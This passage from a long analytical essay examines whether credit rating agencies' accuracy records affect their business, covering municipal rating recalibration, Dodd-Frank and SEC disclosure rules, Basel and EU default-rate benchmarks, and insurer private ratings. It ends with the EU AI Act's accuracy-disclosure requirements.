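A.M. Best is absent because it rated only insurers. S&P and Moody's had the highest default ratios and nearly three-quarters of the market.

Bai then estimated how well past performance predicted market share after allowing for each agency's existing position. Her main regression used 154 yearly market shares and had this form:

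Share this year = constant + 0.85 × share over the previous three years + effects of the eight performance figures

An agency whose earlier share was ten percentage points higher could expect a share 8.5 points higher this year, given the same performance. Seven of the eight performance figures had no statistically significant effect. The eighth, large rating changes in the previous year, was significant only at the weak 10% level, and its effect was in the opposite of the expected direction, since agencies that made more of these changes won slightly more business.

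A Canadian company may prefer a Canadian agency, so Bai repeated the test on foreign issuers only. Existing position again mattered most, with a coefficient of 0.90. The previous year's default ratio and large rating changes were now significant at the 5% level, but both had the wrong sign. The coefficient on fallen angels had the right sign but was significant only at the 10% level.

When Bai narrowed the test to 2007–2009, no performance figure was significant, even though the agencies' failures were by then notorious. But those failures were mostly in structured finance, and she studied only ratings of companies, such as manufacturers, which had little reason to drop Moody's over its CDO ratings.

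### Weaknesses in the test

Bai's default ratio pools all grades, so it depends on which companies an agency rates as well as how accurately it rates them. S&P's average one-year default rates are 0.14% for BBB and 2.93% for B. If two agencies both matched those rates exactly, but one had 90% of its ratings at BBB and 10% at B while the other had 40% at BBB and 60% at B, their pooled ratios would be 0.42% and 1.81%. The second agency would look more than four times worse, although the two are equally accurate. If the large agencies rate more of the risky companies, this alone could produce the wrong signs. Similarly, JCR and R&I are hard to compare with the others because every company in their samples was Japanese.

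Bai divides the defaults in a period by the ratings an agency assigned in that period, instead of following a cohort, so the ratio isn't a default rate in the usual sense either. A cohort's cumulative default rate can't fall as time passes, but JCR's average ratio for industrial companies was 0.9% over one year and 0.5% over three.

The two measures of rating changes have a different problem, because they favour an agency that is slow to correct its mistakes, as S&P was with subprime securities.

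The estimates are also imprecise. If an agency's one-year default ratio rises by five percentage points, the 95% range for the effect on its market share runs from a loss of 3.0 points to a gain of 3.6. The results therefore don't rule out a three-point loss in a single year, which would be a serious penalty. The 154 observations come from seven agencies whose shares change slowly, so they contain less information than 154 independent observations would. And if Moody's won its position decades ago by rating well, that success is counted in the regression as an effect of its position, not its record.

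Bai's data show no sign that a good record won an agency more business, but they are fairly weak evidence that issuers ignored the record. They are even weaker evidence that investors ignored it, because investors have little say in who rates a bond, however closely they study the default tables. The issuer chooses the agency and may want a high rating more than an accurate one.

### The same letter with different default rates

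Comparing debts with the same grade avoids the pooling problem. *Credit ratings across asset classes* (Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Hund, 2017, Review of Finance) does this with ratings that Moody's assigned between 1980 and 2010. The study uses the accuracy ratio to measure discrimination across all grades, where 0 means a random ranking.

| Type of debt | Default rate, A-rated | Accuracy ratio | Downgrades minus upgrades, A-rated |
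|---|---|---|---|
| Municipal | 0.00% | 0.44 | −48.11% |
| Sovereign | 0.00% | 0.36 | −17.71% |
| Corporate | 0.51% | 0.40 | 12.39% |
| Financial | 4.13% | 0.30 | −2.25% |
| Structured finance | 26.97% | 0.16 | 36.39% |

A-rated structured securities defaulted more than 50 times as often as A-rated companies, and Moody's also ranked them less accurately. The 26.97% default rate for structured securities comes from a sample that ended soon after the housing collapse, and many of these securities failed together, so it would be a poor forecast for structured finance in normal times. But the differences in upgrades and downgrades persisted after the study controlled for when each bond was issued. The default rates also vary between versions of the study. According to *All credit ratings not created equal* (2011), an early draft gave 1.83% for companies and 0.49% for municipal bonds, though the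 order of the debt types was the same.

Municipal bonds, which states, cities and other public bodies issue, had the opposite problem, because they were safer than their grades suggested. The 0% in the table covers only a sample of them. The agencies' own figures, grade by grade, appear in the House Financial Services Committee's *Municipal Bond Fairness Act* (2008), a report on a bill to make agencies use each grade consistently. These are cumulative default rates:

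| Grade | Corporate, Moody's | Corporate, S&P | Municipal, Moody's | Municipal, S&P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aaa/AAA | 0.52% | 0.60% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Aa/AA | 0.52% | 1.50% | 0.06% | 0.00% |
| A | 1.29% | 2.91% | 0.03% | 0.23% |
| Baa/BBB | 4.64% | 10.29% | 0.13% | 0.32% |
| Ba/BB | 19.12% | 29.93% | 2.65% | 1.74% |
| B | 43.34% | 53.72% | 11.86% | 8.48% |
| Caa–C/CCC–C | 69.18% | 69.19% | 16.58% | 44.81% |

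In the lowest investment grade, companies rated by Moody's had defaulted about 36 times as often as municipal borrowers, and those rated by S&P 32 times as often. S&P still maintained that its scale did not discriminate against municipal debt, according to Fortune's *Report accuses Moody's of ratings bias* (2011).

For 70 years, Moody's had rated municipal bonds on a separate scale, which judged a city's fiscal strength rather than the risk of loss. This scale was useful for choosing between two cities because it spread cities over more grades. Most A-rated municipal bonds would have been rated AA or higher on the corporate scale. But Moody's used the same letters for both scales, which could easily mislead someone choosing between a city and a company.

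### How much was public before 2008

At least eight years before the crisis, investors could have learned that municipal bonds were unusually safe. BondView's *Municipal Bonds and Defaults* reports that in 1999 Fitch published a study of municipal defaults, which it updated in 2003. In the update, bonds issued between 1987 and 1994 had a cumulative default rate of 0.63%. As *Measuring Municipal Default Risk* explains, Fitch calculated its rates by date of issue and dollar volume, so they didn't show how cities compared with companies that had the same grade.

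Moody's supplied that comparison later. *Are investors fixated on credit ratings?* reports that Moody's was officially discussing the purpose of a new municipal scale by 2002. In March 2007 it published 36 years of default rates and a guide for translating municipal grades into corporate ones, according to *Moody's Default Report* (2007), a bond-market blog post from the following month. In the version of the guide printed by the House Financial Services Committee, a state's general obligation bond (one backed by its power to tax) rated B on the municipal scale would have been rated Baa or A on the corporate scale.

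The broad fact was public by the early 2000s, and the approximate size of the gap was public by March 2007. The gap for structured finance was not yet public, because few of the securities had defaulted.

Municipal bond prices had not caught up with the bonds' default record. According to the blog post *Moody's Default Report*, taxable municipal bonds rated Aaa were trading at about the same spread (the extra yield over US government debt) as corporate bonds rated A. Taxable bonds are the right comparison because the tax exemption on most municipal bonds lowers their yields. Part of the spread may have been fair compensation for bonds that were hard to resell, since about 74% of municipal issues were for $1 million or less. Still, the post says the pricing made no sense.

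Many cities also paid insurers to guarantee their A-rated bonds, which raised the grade to AAA and lowered the interest. Yet in both agencies' figures, A-rated municipal bonds had defaulted less often than AAA companies. In the autumn of 2007 some insurers began to lose their own AAA ratings because of their exposure to mortgage securities, and the bonds they had insured lost theirs too.

### When the letters changed but the borrowers did not

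In the spring of 2010, Moody's moved its municipal ratings to the scale it used for other debt. The change raised the ratings of more than 18,000 municipal entities, according to *The Effect of Credit Ratings on Disclosure*. Some bonds' ratings rose by as many as three notches, while others stayed the same. Nothing had happened to the borrowers, and Moody's said its opinion of them had not changed.

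Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Israelsen (2018), in *Credit Ratings and the Cost of Municipal Financing*, used this as a natural experiment. If yields fell on every municipal bond that spring, the cause might have been the economy. They therefore compared bonds whose letter rose with bonds whose letter stayed the same:

Effect of the new letter = change in yield on upgraded bonds − change in yield on other bonds

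Suppose, with invented numbers, that yields fell from 4.00% to 3.75% on upgraded bonds and from 3.50% to 3.40% on the others. Yields fell by 0.25 percentage points in the first group and 0.10 in the second, so the estimated effect of the letter rating is a fall of 0.15 points.

According to Houben (2019), in *Credit Ratings and the Cost of Municipal Financing (Digest summary)*, yields and spreads fell on upgraded bonds relative to the others, most of all where the upgrade was largest. Upgraded bonds earned unusually high returns around the dates of the change, but not before. The study tested other explanations, including easier trading, shifts in demand for particular bonds and real changes in borrowers' finances, and found that none accounted for the result. Cities with higher letter ratings could also borrow more cheaply. The agencies had claimed that the new scales, which Fitch also adopted,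 would be "yield neutral", but Kriz and Xiao (2017), in *The impact of rating recalibration on municipal bond yield spreads*, found a structural change in the market.

Cornaggia and colleagues rightly conclude that ratings still matter to investors, but this leaves open whether investors were learning something or just reacting to a letter. *Are investors fixated on credit ratings?* argues that they were reacting to the letter. For most bonds, the new grade followed from a formula that Moody's had published beforehand, so an investor could have worked it out before it appeared. Someone who used the default-rate record would have paid more for the bond when the default rates came out, or at the latest when the formula did, but prices moved when the letter changed.

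The second reading fits the timing better, though "fixated" may be unfair to small investors. Misjudging the right yield by 0.2 percentage points on $20,000 of a city's bonds costs $40 a year, and few people would study a translation table to avoid that. Houben also notes that ratings had the most influence where investors had little other information, as one would expect if people use the letter as a substitute for research.

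Some investors had understood the two scales all along. In *The interest cost of split-rated municipal bonds before and after Moody's recalibration*, Benson and Marks (2022) studied bonds that Moody's and S&P graded differently. Before the 2010 recalibration, investors ignored S&P's rating when it was the lower one. That makes sense if they knew Moody's was stricter with cities, because a higher grade from Moody's would then be especially reassuring. After the recalibration, they took S&P's lower ratings into account.

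Moody's and Fitch gained market share and earned higher fees after raising their municipal ratings, whereas Bai's study had found no visible reward for a better record. *The role of credit rating changes on opacity in the municipal bond market* found that upgraded municipalities published less financial information than others. This left investors more dependent on the ratings.

The new scale did not fully close the gap. *Muni Default History Poses a Ratings Riddle* (Bond Case Briefs, 2015) gives a ten-year default rate of 0.32% for municipal bonds rated Baa and 0.49% for companies rated Aaa. The municipal bonds paid higher yields despite their lower default rate.

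### Effort, brand and regulation

Bai blames the effort needed to use the figures. Agencies used different sector categories, rating symbols and data formats, and published large files on separate websites, so comparing agencies took a lot of manual work. She cites psychological research showing that people rely on simple cues when information is complex. In one experiment she describes, by Edward Russo, a shop replaced the separate unit-price tags on its products with a list ordered by unit price. The list gave the same information with less effort, and customers spent 2% less on average.

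The effort of using the figures is a good explanation for why someone with $20,000 in city bonds didn't act on them. It is much less convincing for a $1 billion fund, which would gain $1 million a year by raising its return by 0.1 percentage points, enough to pay several analysts to clean up the rating files that Bloomberg already sold.

Brand could matter even to well-informed readers. A company treasurer may have to justify hiring a little-known agency to suspicious investors, but wouldn't have to defend hiring Moody's. Bai's finding that an agency's existing share predicts its future share fits this explanation. The insurance sector also fits, because a specialist could lead where buyers knew its name, and A.M. Best had 40.6% of new ratings there, ahead of both Moody's and S&P.

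Bai proposes requiring agencies to use common formats, requiring issuers to justify their choice of agency by its record, and creating a body to rank the agencies. To support the ranking, she cites a study of Morningstar's star ratings for mutual funds, in which investors moved money when a fund's number of stars changed, whatever had happened to its underlying performance. Investors treated municipal letter ratings the same way in 2010. A star rating for agencies would save effort, but it might become one more symbol that people trust without checking what it is based on.

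The third explanation is that regulation rewards investors for holding highly rated debt, whether or not the rating is accurate. Suppose a bank must hold $2 of its own capital against every $100 of AAA debt and $8 against every $100 of BBB debt, and each dollar of capital costs it 10 cents a year more than borrowed money. An AAA rating then saves the bank 60 cents a year per $100 of debt. It can profit from a bond rated AAA that it knows is really BBB, as long as the extra expected losses are below 60 cents, so even perfect knowledge of the default record would not change its decision.

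Partnoy (1999), in *The Siskel and Ebert of Financial Markets?*, argues that ratings had become more important since the mid-1970s because a growing number of rules depended on them, even though, in his judgment, their information had become less valuable. These rules let agencies sell access to favourable treatment, which he calls a "regulatory license". His explanation differs from the usual view that agencies prospered because investors trusted their information. Thomas McGuire, a senior Moody's executive, had complained in 1995 that regulators' use of ratings was a "chronic sickness" in the business.

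Christian Opp, Marcus Opp and Milton Harris later modelled the problem in *Rating agencies in the face of regulation* (2013). If the regulatory advantage of a high rating is large enough, the agency in their model stops collecting information about borrowers and gives them high ratings anyway. A smaller advantage can make ratings either more or less informative.

The municipal market helps to separate regulation from the other two explanations. Most of its investors are individuals, whom capital rules do not affect, yet Cornaggia and colleagues found that the letter rating still moved prices there. So investors can follow a letter rating over the default record even without regulation. But because this market has few regulated buyers, it can't show how much regulation mattered to the banks and insurers that bought AAA mortgage securities.

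By the end of Bai's period all seven agencies were registered with the SEC, so favourable rules alone can't explain why Moody's had a much larger market share than DBRS. Brand explains that better, though rules can still explain why issuers needed a registered agency at all.

The evidence from structured finance is harder to interpret because two explanations fit it. *Credit ratings across asset classes* attributes the differences in standards partly to agencies' incentives, because Moody's was most lenient where it earned most. In 2005 it earned about 2.5 times as much from structured ratings as from corporate bonds. The study rejects the other explanation, that regulated investors pressed for inflated ratings, because they would have done so for every kind of debt. But rules that reward AAA would encourage inflation mainly in structured finance, where an arranger can redraw the tranches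 of a mortgage pool until most of it earns AAA. A city has no similar way to raise the rating on its bonds. Fees from structured finance would then rise with the volume of deals, so investor pressure could also explain why Moody's was most lenient where it earned most.

Partnoy proposed that regulators use credit spreads instead of ratings, since spreads reflect what investors collectively think of a borrower. But municipal spreads moved when only the letter rating had changed, so a rule based on spreads would still depend partly on the rating agencies.

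The most direct test would be to stop rewarding letter ratings in regulation and see whether large investors began to use the published default rates. In 2010, Congress ordered regulators to remove references to ratings from their rules, but Partnoy (2017), in *What's (Still) Wrong with Credit Ratings?*, found that regulatory reliance on them was still pervasive.

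## What changed after 2008: common formats and default rates with consequences

The Dodd-Frank Act, the US financial reform law of July 2010, addressed both disclosure and the use of ratings in regulation. Congress told the SEC to make agencies publish performance figures that covered withdrawn ratings, were comparable across agencies, and were clear to inexperienced investors. The SEC took four years to finish the rules. *Nationally Recognized Statistical Rating Organizations* (2014) replaced the agencies' various methods for calculating these figures with a single one, which has applied to Exhibit 1 since January 1, 2015.

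### One method for every agency

Each agency now produces three tables for every class of ratings, covering the one, three and ten years up to the latest year-end. Structured finance has separate tables for seven kinds of product, including home mortgage securities and CDOs. An agency fills in each table as follows:

1. It takes the ratings outstanding on the start date, leaving out debts it already considers in default. A company counts once, under its rating as a borrower or, if it has none, the rating of its senior unsecured debt. In structured finance, every rated tranche counts.
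2. It sorts the ratings by grade and publishes the number in each.
3. It gives each rating exactly one outcome: the same grade at the end, a different grade, default, paid off, or withdrawn for some other reason.
4. It divides the number of ratings with each outcome by the number at the start, so that every row adds up to 100%.

This is the simple formula with withdrawals left in, which gave 4.0% for the invented cohort of 1,000 debts.

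A default counts if it happens at any time in the period, whatever the agency does with the rating afterwards. The SEC explained why with an example in which 144 of 3,600 BBB ratings default, a rate of 4%. If the table recorded only each rating's status on the last day, the agency could withdraw 100 of the defaulted ratings and report a rate of 1.2%.

The standard definition of default has three tests, any one of which is enough. The first is a missed payment of principal or interest, once any grace period has run out. The second is a write-down or similar loss of principal. The SEC added this test after S&P pointed out that some securitizations legally owe investors only what the pool collects, so investors can lose money without a missed payment. The third is anything else the agency itself calls a default.

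DBRS objected that requiring an agency to record a default against its own judgment came "dangerously close" to regulating the ratings themselves. The SEC replied that the definition applied only to the statistics and that agencies could still rate debt however they liked, an answer it could also have given in 2007. Better Markets, which campaigns for stricter financial regulation, objected that the third test brought back the agencies' own definitions. The SEC answered that an agency's own definition could only add defaults, and would rarely add any.

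An agency's own definition of default may add quite a lot to its count of corporate defaults. More than half of the corporate defaults that S&P counted in 2024 were distressed exchanges, which need not involve a missed payment, so such an exchange may count only if the agency's own definition covers it. Japan Credit Rating Agency's *Credit ratings performance measurement statistics*, its exhibit for 2024, treats debt forgiveness by a particular creditor as a default. The definition that Egan-Jones, a small US agency, publishes with its exhibit mentions missed payments and bankruptcy filings but not exchanges. Two agencies could still report different default rates for the same companies, and the one with the broader definition would look worse.

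Agencies also disagreed about using a single cohort. DBRS preferred an average of many cohorts, because one cohort gives volatile results, especially for an agency with few ratings. S&P thought a single cohort was the clearest method. The SEC agreed with S&P, but let agencies link to averages published elsewhere. The single cohort now leaves out the 2008 crisis. In the exhibits for 2024, even the ten-year tables start at the end of 2014, so they don't show how an agency's ratings held up in the crisis.

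### Reading one row

The three-year corporate table in Egan-Jones' *2025 Form NRSRO Annual Certification* (2025) starts with 232 companies rated B on December 31, 2021. The shares below come from that row and are matched to outcomes by their order, and the company counts are calculated from the shares.

| Outcome by December 31, 2024 | Share | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| Upgraded | 23.8% | 55 |
| Still B | 31.5% | 73 |
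| Downgraded | 6.9% | 16 |
| Defaulted | 4.7% | 11 |
| Withdrawn | 33.1% | 77 |

The row has no "paid off" figure. The SEC dropped that outcome for ratings of whole companies after S&P said it would be hard to track whether a company had repaid all its debts. The 77 companies whose ratings were withdrawn may therefore include some that repaid everything and some that were in serious trouble.

Because Egan-Jones has to publish the number of companies, a reader can recalculate the rate. Removing the 77 companies whose ratings it withdrew gives 11 ÷ 155, or 7.1%. If ten of those 77 later defaulted, the true rate for the cohort was 21 ÷ 232, or 9.1%. Egan-Jones does not have to find out whether any did, because the final rule does not require agencies to track companies after withdrawing their ratings. The SEC had asked whether they should, and Moody's and S&P said no.

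The count also indicates how precise the rate is. If the 232 companies defaulted independently, 11 defaults would be compatible with a true rate of about 3% to 8%. Small agencies have much less data. Of the 621 companies in Japan Credit Rating Agency's one-year table, only ten had speculative grades, and two of those were rated BB, so a single default between them would have produced a BB default rate of 50%.

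An agency can still improve its transition rates by withdrawing ratings it would otherwise have to downgrade. In another of the SEC's examples, 37% of BBB ratings end the period at a speculative grade, and withdrawing 400 of them brings this down to 26%. The withdrawn column would rise by the same 11 percentage points, so an attentive reader would notice, but couldn't tell whether the agency had a good reason for the withdrawals.

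### Rating histories and the EU repository

In 2011 the SEC also proposed to scrap the 10% sample of rating histories and extend the full-history requirement to every rating outstanding on June 26, 2007, however old. This would have brought in borrowers such as Ford, which GAO had found missing from one agency's file. The final rule covered older ratings only if they were still outstanding in June 2012 or later. An agency must keep each history online, in the machine-readable format XBRL, for 15 years after withdrawing the rating. Researchers can therefore calculate default rates with their own formulas, but the required data starts after the worst of the mortgage downgrades.

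In the EU, a public authority calculates default rates. Under a 2009 regulation, registered agencies must send their historical performance data to a central repository. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's markets regulator, opened the repository to the public in 2012. Agencies submit their records in a standard form. Users can pick an agency, a period and a type of rating, and the repository produces default rates and transition matrices by the same method for every agency. In 2016, ESMA added the European Rating Platform, a free service that shows individual ratings but leaves out those that agencies sell only to subscribers.

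The repository removes most of the manual work that Bai blamed for the neglect of the US figures, and it stops agencies from choosing a flattering formula. ESMA still depends on the agencies to report which debts defaulted and why they withdrew a rating.

### Default rates that affect bank capital

A common format makes a bad record easier to find, but someone still has to act on it. Under international banking rules, supervisors are responsible for doing so. Basel II is a set of capital standards first published in 2004 by the Basel Committee, a group of central banks and bank supervisors. In its simplest approach, a bank multiplies each loan by a risk weight and holds capital of at least 8% of the result. For loans to companies, the weight is 20% for grades from AAA to AA, 50% for A, 100% for BBB and BB, and 150% below that.

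These weights make sense only if one agency's A is about as safe as another's, so the Basel Committee set benchmarks for the share of debts in each grade that default within three years. The EU adopted these benchmarks in a 2016 regulation that assigns each agency's grades to six "credit quality steps", and added a range of acceptable long-run default rates for each step.

| Usual grade | EU step | Long-run benchmark | EU long-run range | Monitoring level | Trigger level |
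|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAA and AA | 1 | 0.10% | 0–0.16% | 0.8% | 1.2% |
| A | 2 | 0.25% | 0.17–0.54% | 1.0% | 1.3% |
| BBB | 3 | 1.00% | 0.55–2.39% | 2.4% | 3.0% |
| BB | 4 | 7.50% | 2.40–10.99% | 11.0% | 12.4% |
| B | 5 | 20.00% | 11.00–26.49% | 28.6% | 35.0% |
| CCC and below | 6 | 34.00% | 26.50–100% | None | None |

Under Basel II, supervisors compare an agency's ten-year average default rate with the long-run benchmark, and its two most recent three-year rates with the monitoring and trigger levels. If a recent rate is above the monitoring level, the supervisor should ask the agency to explain why. If it is above the trigger level, the supervisor presumes that the agency's standards are too weak or that it is not applying them properly. If the rate exceeds the trigger level two years in a row, the supervisor is expected to treat the grade as a lower one, unless it concludes that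 something other than weak standards was the cause. The supervisor can restore the grade's original treatment once the rate has stayed below the monitoring level for two years in a row.

Suppose an agency has 2,000 companies rated A, and 30 of them default within three years. In the next year's cohort, 28 out of 2,000 default. The rates are 1.5% and 1.4%, both above the 1.3% trigger. The supervisor finds no good excuse for them, so it treats the agency's A as a BBB, which raises the risk weight from 50% to 100%. A bank that has lent $100 million to these companies must now hold $8 million of capital against the loans instead of $4 million. If each dollar of capital costs the bank 10 cents a year more than borrowed money, the change costs it $400,000 a year.

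The bank would then prefer borrowers with an A from another agency, giving borrowers rated by this agency a reason to switch. Only the supervisor would need to read the default tables. This addresses the problem in the municipal market, where investors followed the letter rating and ignored the default record, because the record now affects the rating's value to the bank.

The penalty is uneven, however. Under Basel II, moving a BBB grade down to BB did not change the risk weight for corporate loans, which was 100% for both grades. The Basel Committee later lowered the weight for BBB companies to 75%.

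### How well the benchmarks work

The trigger levels are high because they have to allow for recessions. For A, the trigger is more than five times the long-run benchmark. An agency whose A-rated companies default at 0.75%, three times the benchmark, would usually stay below even the monitoring level. The EU's long-run ranges detect such steady leniency better, because an average of 0.75% falls in the range for step 3, which usually corresponds to BBB.

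The EU method also counts each withdrawn rating as half a rating. For Egan-Jones's B-rated companies, this gives a default rate of 11 ÷ (232 − 38.5), or 5.7%, which is between the unadjusted 4.7% and the 7.1% with withdrawals removed. This rate is well below the benchmark for B, but one cohort from three fairly good years is weak evidence of the long-run average, which the mapping mostly depends on.

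Small agencies are again the hardest to judge. If an agency has 50 companies rated A and their true default rate is exactly 0.25%, there is a 12% chance that at least one defaults within three years. One default would make the observed rate 2%, well above the trigger. The EU therefore checks whether an agency has enough ratings in a grade, using one divided by the benchmark as a guide, which gives 400 ratings for A and 1,000 for AAA and AA. Even 1,000 is rather few, because by the rule of 3 ÷ *n*, a record of 1,000 ratings without a default is compatible with a true rate of 0.3%, which belongs in step 2. When an agency has too few ratings, the EU authorities give more weight to other evidence, such as how the agency defines its grades.

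Requiring two breaches in a row is less of a safeguard than it seems. Consecutive three-year cohorts share two of their three years, so a single wave of defaults can cause both breaches.

The most serious weakness is delay. Nobody can calculate a three-year default rate for ratings outstanding at the end of 2006 until the end of 2009, and a second breach could not be established until the end of 2010. The EU maps securitization ratings under a separate regulation, but even if supervisors had applied such a test to mortgage securities, most of the losses would have happened first. The threat of a later penalty might still have made the agencies more careful in 2005, when they were competing for deals. But the penalty also gives agencies a reason to keep the reported default rate low by other means, such as withdrawing weak ratings or defining default narrowly. The penalty therefore works best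 when the authority that sets it also sets the definitions used to calculate the rate.

The EU's 2016 mapping kept the usual correspondence between grades and steps for S&P, Moody's and Fitch. Their corporate ratings may have justified this, which would fit their reasonably good record in rating companies, or the benchmarks may be too easy to meet.

### Removing ratings, assigning raters and suing them

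Congress took the opposite approach from Basel II. Dodd-Frank told federal regulators to replace references to ratings in their rules with other measures of risk. In 2013 the SEC removed ratings from its capital rule for securities dealers. US bank regulators gave nearly all corporate loans a risk weight of 100%. A bank can no longer reduce its required capital by lending to a company with an inflated AAA, but it also has to hold as much capital against a loan to the safest company as against one to a company close to bankruptcy. And because ratings no longer affect capital, regulators cannot penalize an agency by giving its grades higher risk weights.

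Dodd-Frank created one sanction linked to accuracy. The SEC can suspend or revoke an agency's registration in a class of ratings if the agency lacks the resources to produce those ratings with integrity. In deciding this, the SEC must consider whether the ratings have been inaccurate over a sustained period. Congress did not say how inaccurate, or for how long, so the sanction has no fixed threshold like the Basel trigger.

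Egan-Jones was the first agency to lose part of its registration, but for a different reason. In January 2013 the SEC revoked its registration for asset-backed and government securities. *Egan-Jones becomes first rating agency to be barred by SEC*, a Risk.net article, reports that the SEC had accused the agency of lying in its application. Egan-Jones applied again in October 2025. Bloomberg Law's *SEC Questions Egan-Jones Over Bid to Again Rate Government Debt* (2026) reports that the SEC doubted the agency's financial and managerial resources, and in August 2026 the SEC rejected the application. Egan-Jones (2026) said it expected to be able to address any concerns and that its other registrations were unaffected.

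Senator Al Franken proposed a more radical change, which would have limited issuers' power to choose their own agencies. Under his amendment, which the Senate passed in May 2010, a board made up mainly of investors would have chosen the agency that gave each new structured security its first rating. The issuer would still have paid, and could have bought further ratings elsewhere. The board would also have reviewed the agencies' accuracy each year and could have used the results in assigning work. Agencies would then have had little reason to please issuers, and a good record could have brought them more business. Bai found no sign that a good record did so in the existing market.

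The amendment drew reasonable objections. Investors might have taken an assigned rating as a government endorsement, and agencies guaranteed a share of the work might have put less effort into it. The board would also have had to measure accuracy in structured finance, where a bad rating can look good for years. Congress replaced the amendment with a study, and the SEC's *Office of Credit Ratings Reports and Studies* lists the resulting staff report, from December 2012. The SEC has never set up an assignment system.

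Congress also tried to make agencies easier to sue. Previously, when an issuer quoted a registered agency's rating in its offering documents, the agency was not liable as an expert for misleading statements. Dodd-Frank ended this exemption in July 2010, and the agencies then refused to let issuers quote their ratings. SEC rules required those ratings in the documents for many asset-backed securities, so new deals of this kind could not go ahead. Within days the SEC allowed issuers to leave the ratings out, and in November it extended that permission indefinitely. The agencies kept rating the deals without taking on the new liability. Dodd-Frank also made it easier to bring fraud claims against agencies that recklessly failed to check the facts behind a rating, and that provision stayed in force.

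### Did ratings improve?

The best-known test is *Impact of the Dodd-Frank Act on credit ratings* (2015), by Valentin Dimitrov, Darius Palia and Leo Tang. They compared corporate bond ratings from before and after July 2010 and found no evidence that the Act had made them more accurate or informative. After allowing for companies' finances and the state of the economy, agencies gave lower ratings and issued more false warnings after the Act, and their downgrades moved bond and share prices less. These effects were stronger in industries where Fitch had a small market share, which they take to mean that agencies with a valuable reputation were protecting themselves by erring on the low side.

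Their measure of false warnings is rather harsh because it counts a speculative grade as false if the company does not default within a year. In S&P's long-run figures, about 97% of B-rated companies survive the year, so nearly every B rating would count as a false warning even if B were perfectly calibrated. The weaker price reactions are better evidence that downgrades had become less informative, although investors may instead have learned to get the news elsewhere first.

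The study is also better evidence about the threat of lawsuits and penalties than about disclosure. Its data ends in 2012, before the SEC adopted the common format. It also covers corporate bonds, whose ratings were already much better than those of mortgage securities. If agencies had been lenient with mortgage securities, more cautious ratings might have been an improvement there.

In his 2017 article, Partnoy found that regulators still relied on ratings. He also argues more broadly that the reforms failed, and that neither of the two main remedies, removing ratings from regulation and making agencies liable, really took effect. The retreat over offering documents supports his claim about liability. He is also right that much of the regulatory reliance on ratings survived, though federal bank and dealer rules did change substantially.

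No study isolates the effect of the disclosure rules on the accuracy of ratings or on which agencies win business. Such a study would be hard to do because the 2014 format applied to every registered agency at once, leaving no obvious comparison group, and arrived together with new rules on conflicts of interest and internal controls. SEC staff examine the agencies every year, and the SEC published their 2025 report in April 2026. Those examinations can establish whether an agency follows the rules, but not whether Exhibit 1 has changed the decisions of investors such as pension funds.

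### Private ratings at US insurers

Dodd-Frank's order to remove ratings applied only to federal regulators, but states regulate US insurers. Their joint body, the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), still converts most agency ratings directly into capital requirements. Many of these ratings are now private, visible only to the borrower and selected investors. Rosanes (2026), in *Private credit now dominates life insurer bonds as NAIC rewrites the rulebook*, reports that nearly half of US life insurers' bonds are privately placed, meaning the borrower sold them directly to a few investors. A private rating lets the borrower keep its finances confidential, but it also stops outsiders from comparing the grade with other agencies' views of the same debt.

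NAIC staff compared 109 private ratings with grades from the NAIC's own analysts and reported that the private ratings were about 2.7 notches higher on average. The smaller agencies that issue many private ratings disputed the finding, and the NAIC withdrew the report in 2025. The sample was small, and the NAIC's analysts could have been too strict. But the Bank for International Settlements also warned in October 2025 that private loan ratings might be "systemically" inflated, according to the title of a Financial Times article listed in an ESMA (2026) document.

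KBRA (2026), one of the agencies concerned, found that its private and public ratings were almost equally stable over their lifetimes, with stability ratios of 96.1% and 96%. Stable ratings can still be inflated, because a rating can start three notches too high and stay there. Default rates by grade would be better evidence, though much of this debt is too new for them to prove much.

Since January 2026, NAIC analysts have been able to challenge an individual rating before any default occurs if their own assessment differs by at least three notches. The NAIC can then stop using that rating to set the insurer's capital. Such a check could have caught an inflated mortgage rating in 2006, when the default tables still looked excellent. It only works if the analysts are good enough to overrule an agency, and there are far too many ratings for them to redo each one.

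The dispute has since widened. Rodriguez (2026), in *NAIC targets $1.2 trillion in insurer private credit with tighter solvency rules*, reported that in September 2026 the NAIC was planning further checks on the ratings and valuations of insurers' $1.2 trillion of private credit. That month the NAIC also defended its supervision to Senator Elizabeth Warren, according to Claims Journal's *Insurance Regulators Defend State-Led Model in Reply to Warren* (2026). In October, St. Clair (2026) reported in *NAIC proposal hints at wider scrutiny of insurer investments* that life insurers were opposing a proposed change to the capital rules for asset-backed securities.

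## What AI rules require on accuracy and confidence

Companies that sell AI for hiring, credit scoring and similar uses in the European Union will soon have to declare a performance figure of their own. The EU's AI Act of 2024 classes these systems as high-risk because Annex III lists their uses. It also classes AI as high-risk when it is a safety part of a product covered by Annex I, such as a medical device. Most duties fall on the provider, the company that develops the system or markets it under its own name. The deployer, such as the employer or bank that uses the system, has fewer.

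Under *Article 15* of the Act, a high-risk system must reach "an appropriate level of accuracy" and keep it up throughout its life. Paragraph 3 requires the provider to declare the accuracy levels and the metrics behind them in the instructions for use. The metric is the measure, such as the share of right answers, and the level is the score. Other parts of the Act add detail:

| Provision | Who must act | What it requires | Main reader |
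|---|---|---|---|
| Article 15(3) | Provider | Accuracy levels and metrics | Deployer |
| Article 13 | Provider | The accuracy to expect, known circumstances that could change it and, when appropriate, performance for particular groups | Deployer |
| Annex IV | Provider | Test methods, a description of the test data, signed test reports, and why the metrics suit the system | Regulator |
| Article 26 | Deployer | Following the instructions, human oversight, monitoring, and keeping logs for at least six months | Deployer's own staff |

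For most Annex III uses, the provider must also upload the instructions to a public EU database, so outsiders should be able to read the declared figure. Policing and border control are the main exceptions. In the preamble (European Commission, *Recital 74*), lawmakers urge providers to state expected performance clearly and without "misleading statements".

Deployers don't have to measure or publish how often a system errs in use. Providers must collect performance data after a system goes on sale, but they depend on deployers for much of it. If that data showed accuracy well below the declared level, the provider would presumably have to correct the instructions, because Article 13 covers the accuracy that "can be expected", not just a past test score.

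None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for Annex III uses and August 2027 for Annex I products, but the Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments the European Parliament adopted in June 2026, moved those dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, also shows the Act taking full effect in 2028. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that the EU mainly gained time. This seems right for the accuracy duty, since the delay does not change the wording of Article 15(3).

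### Accuracy of the system, confidence in an answer

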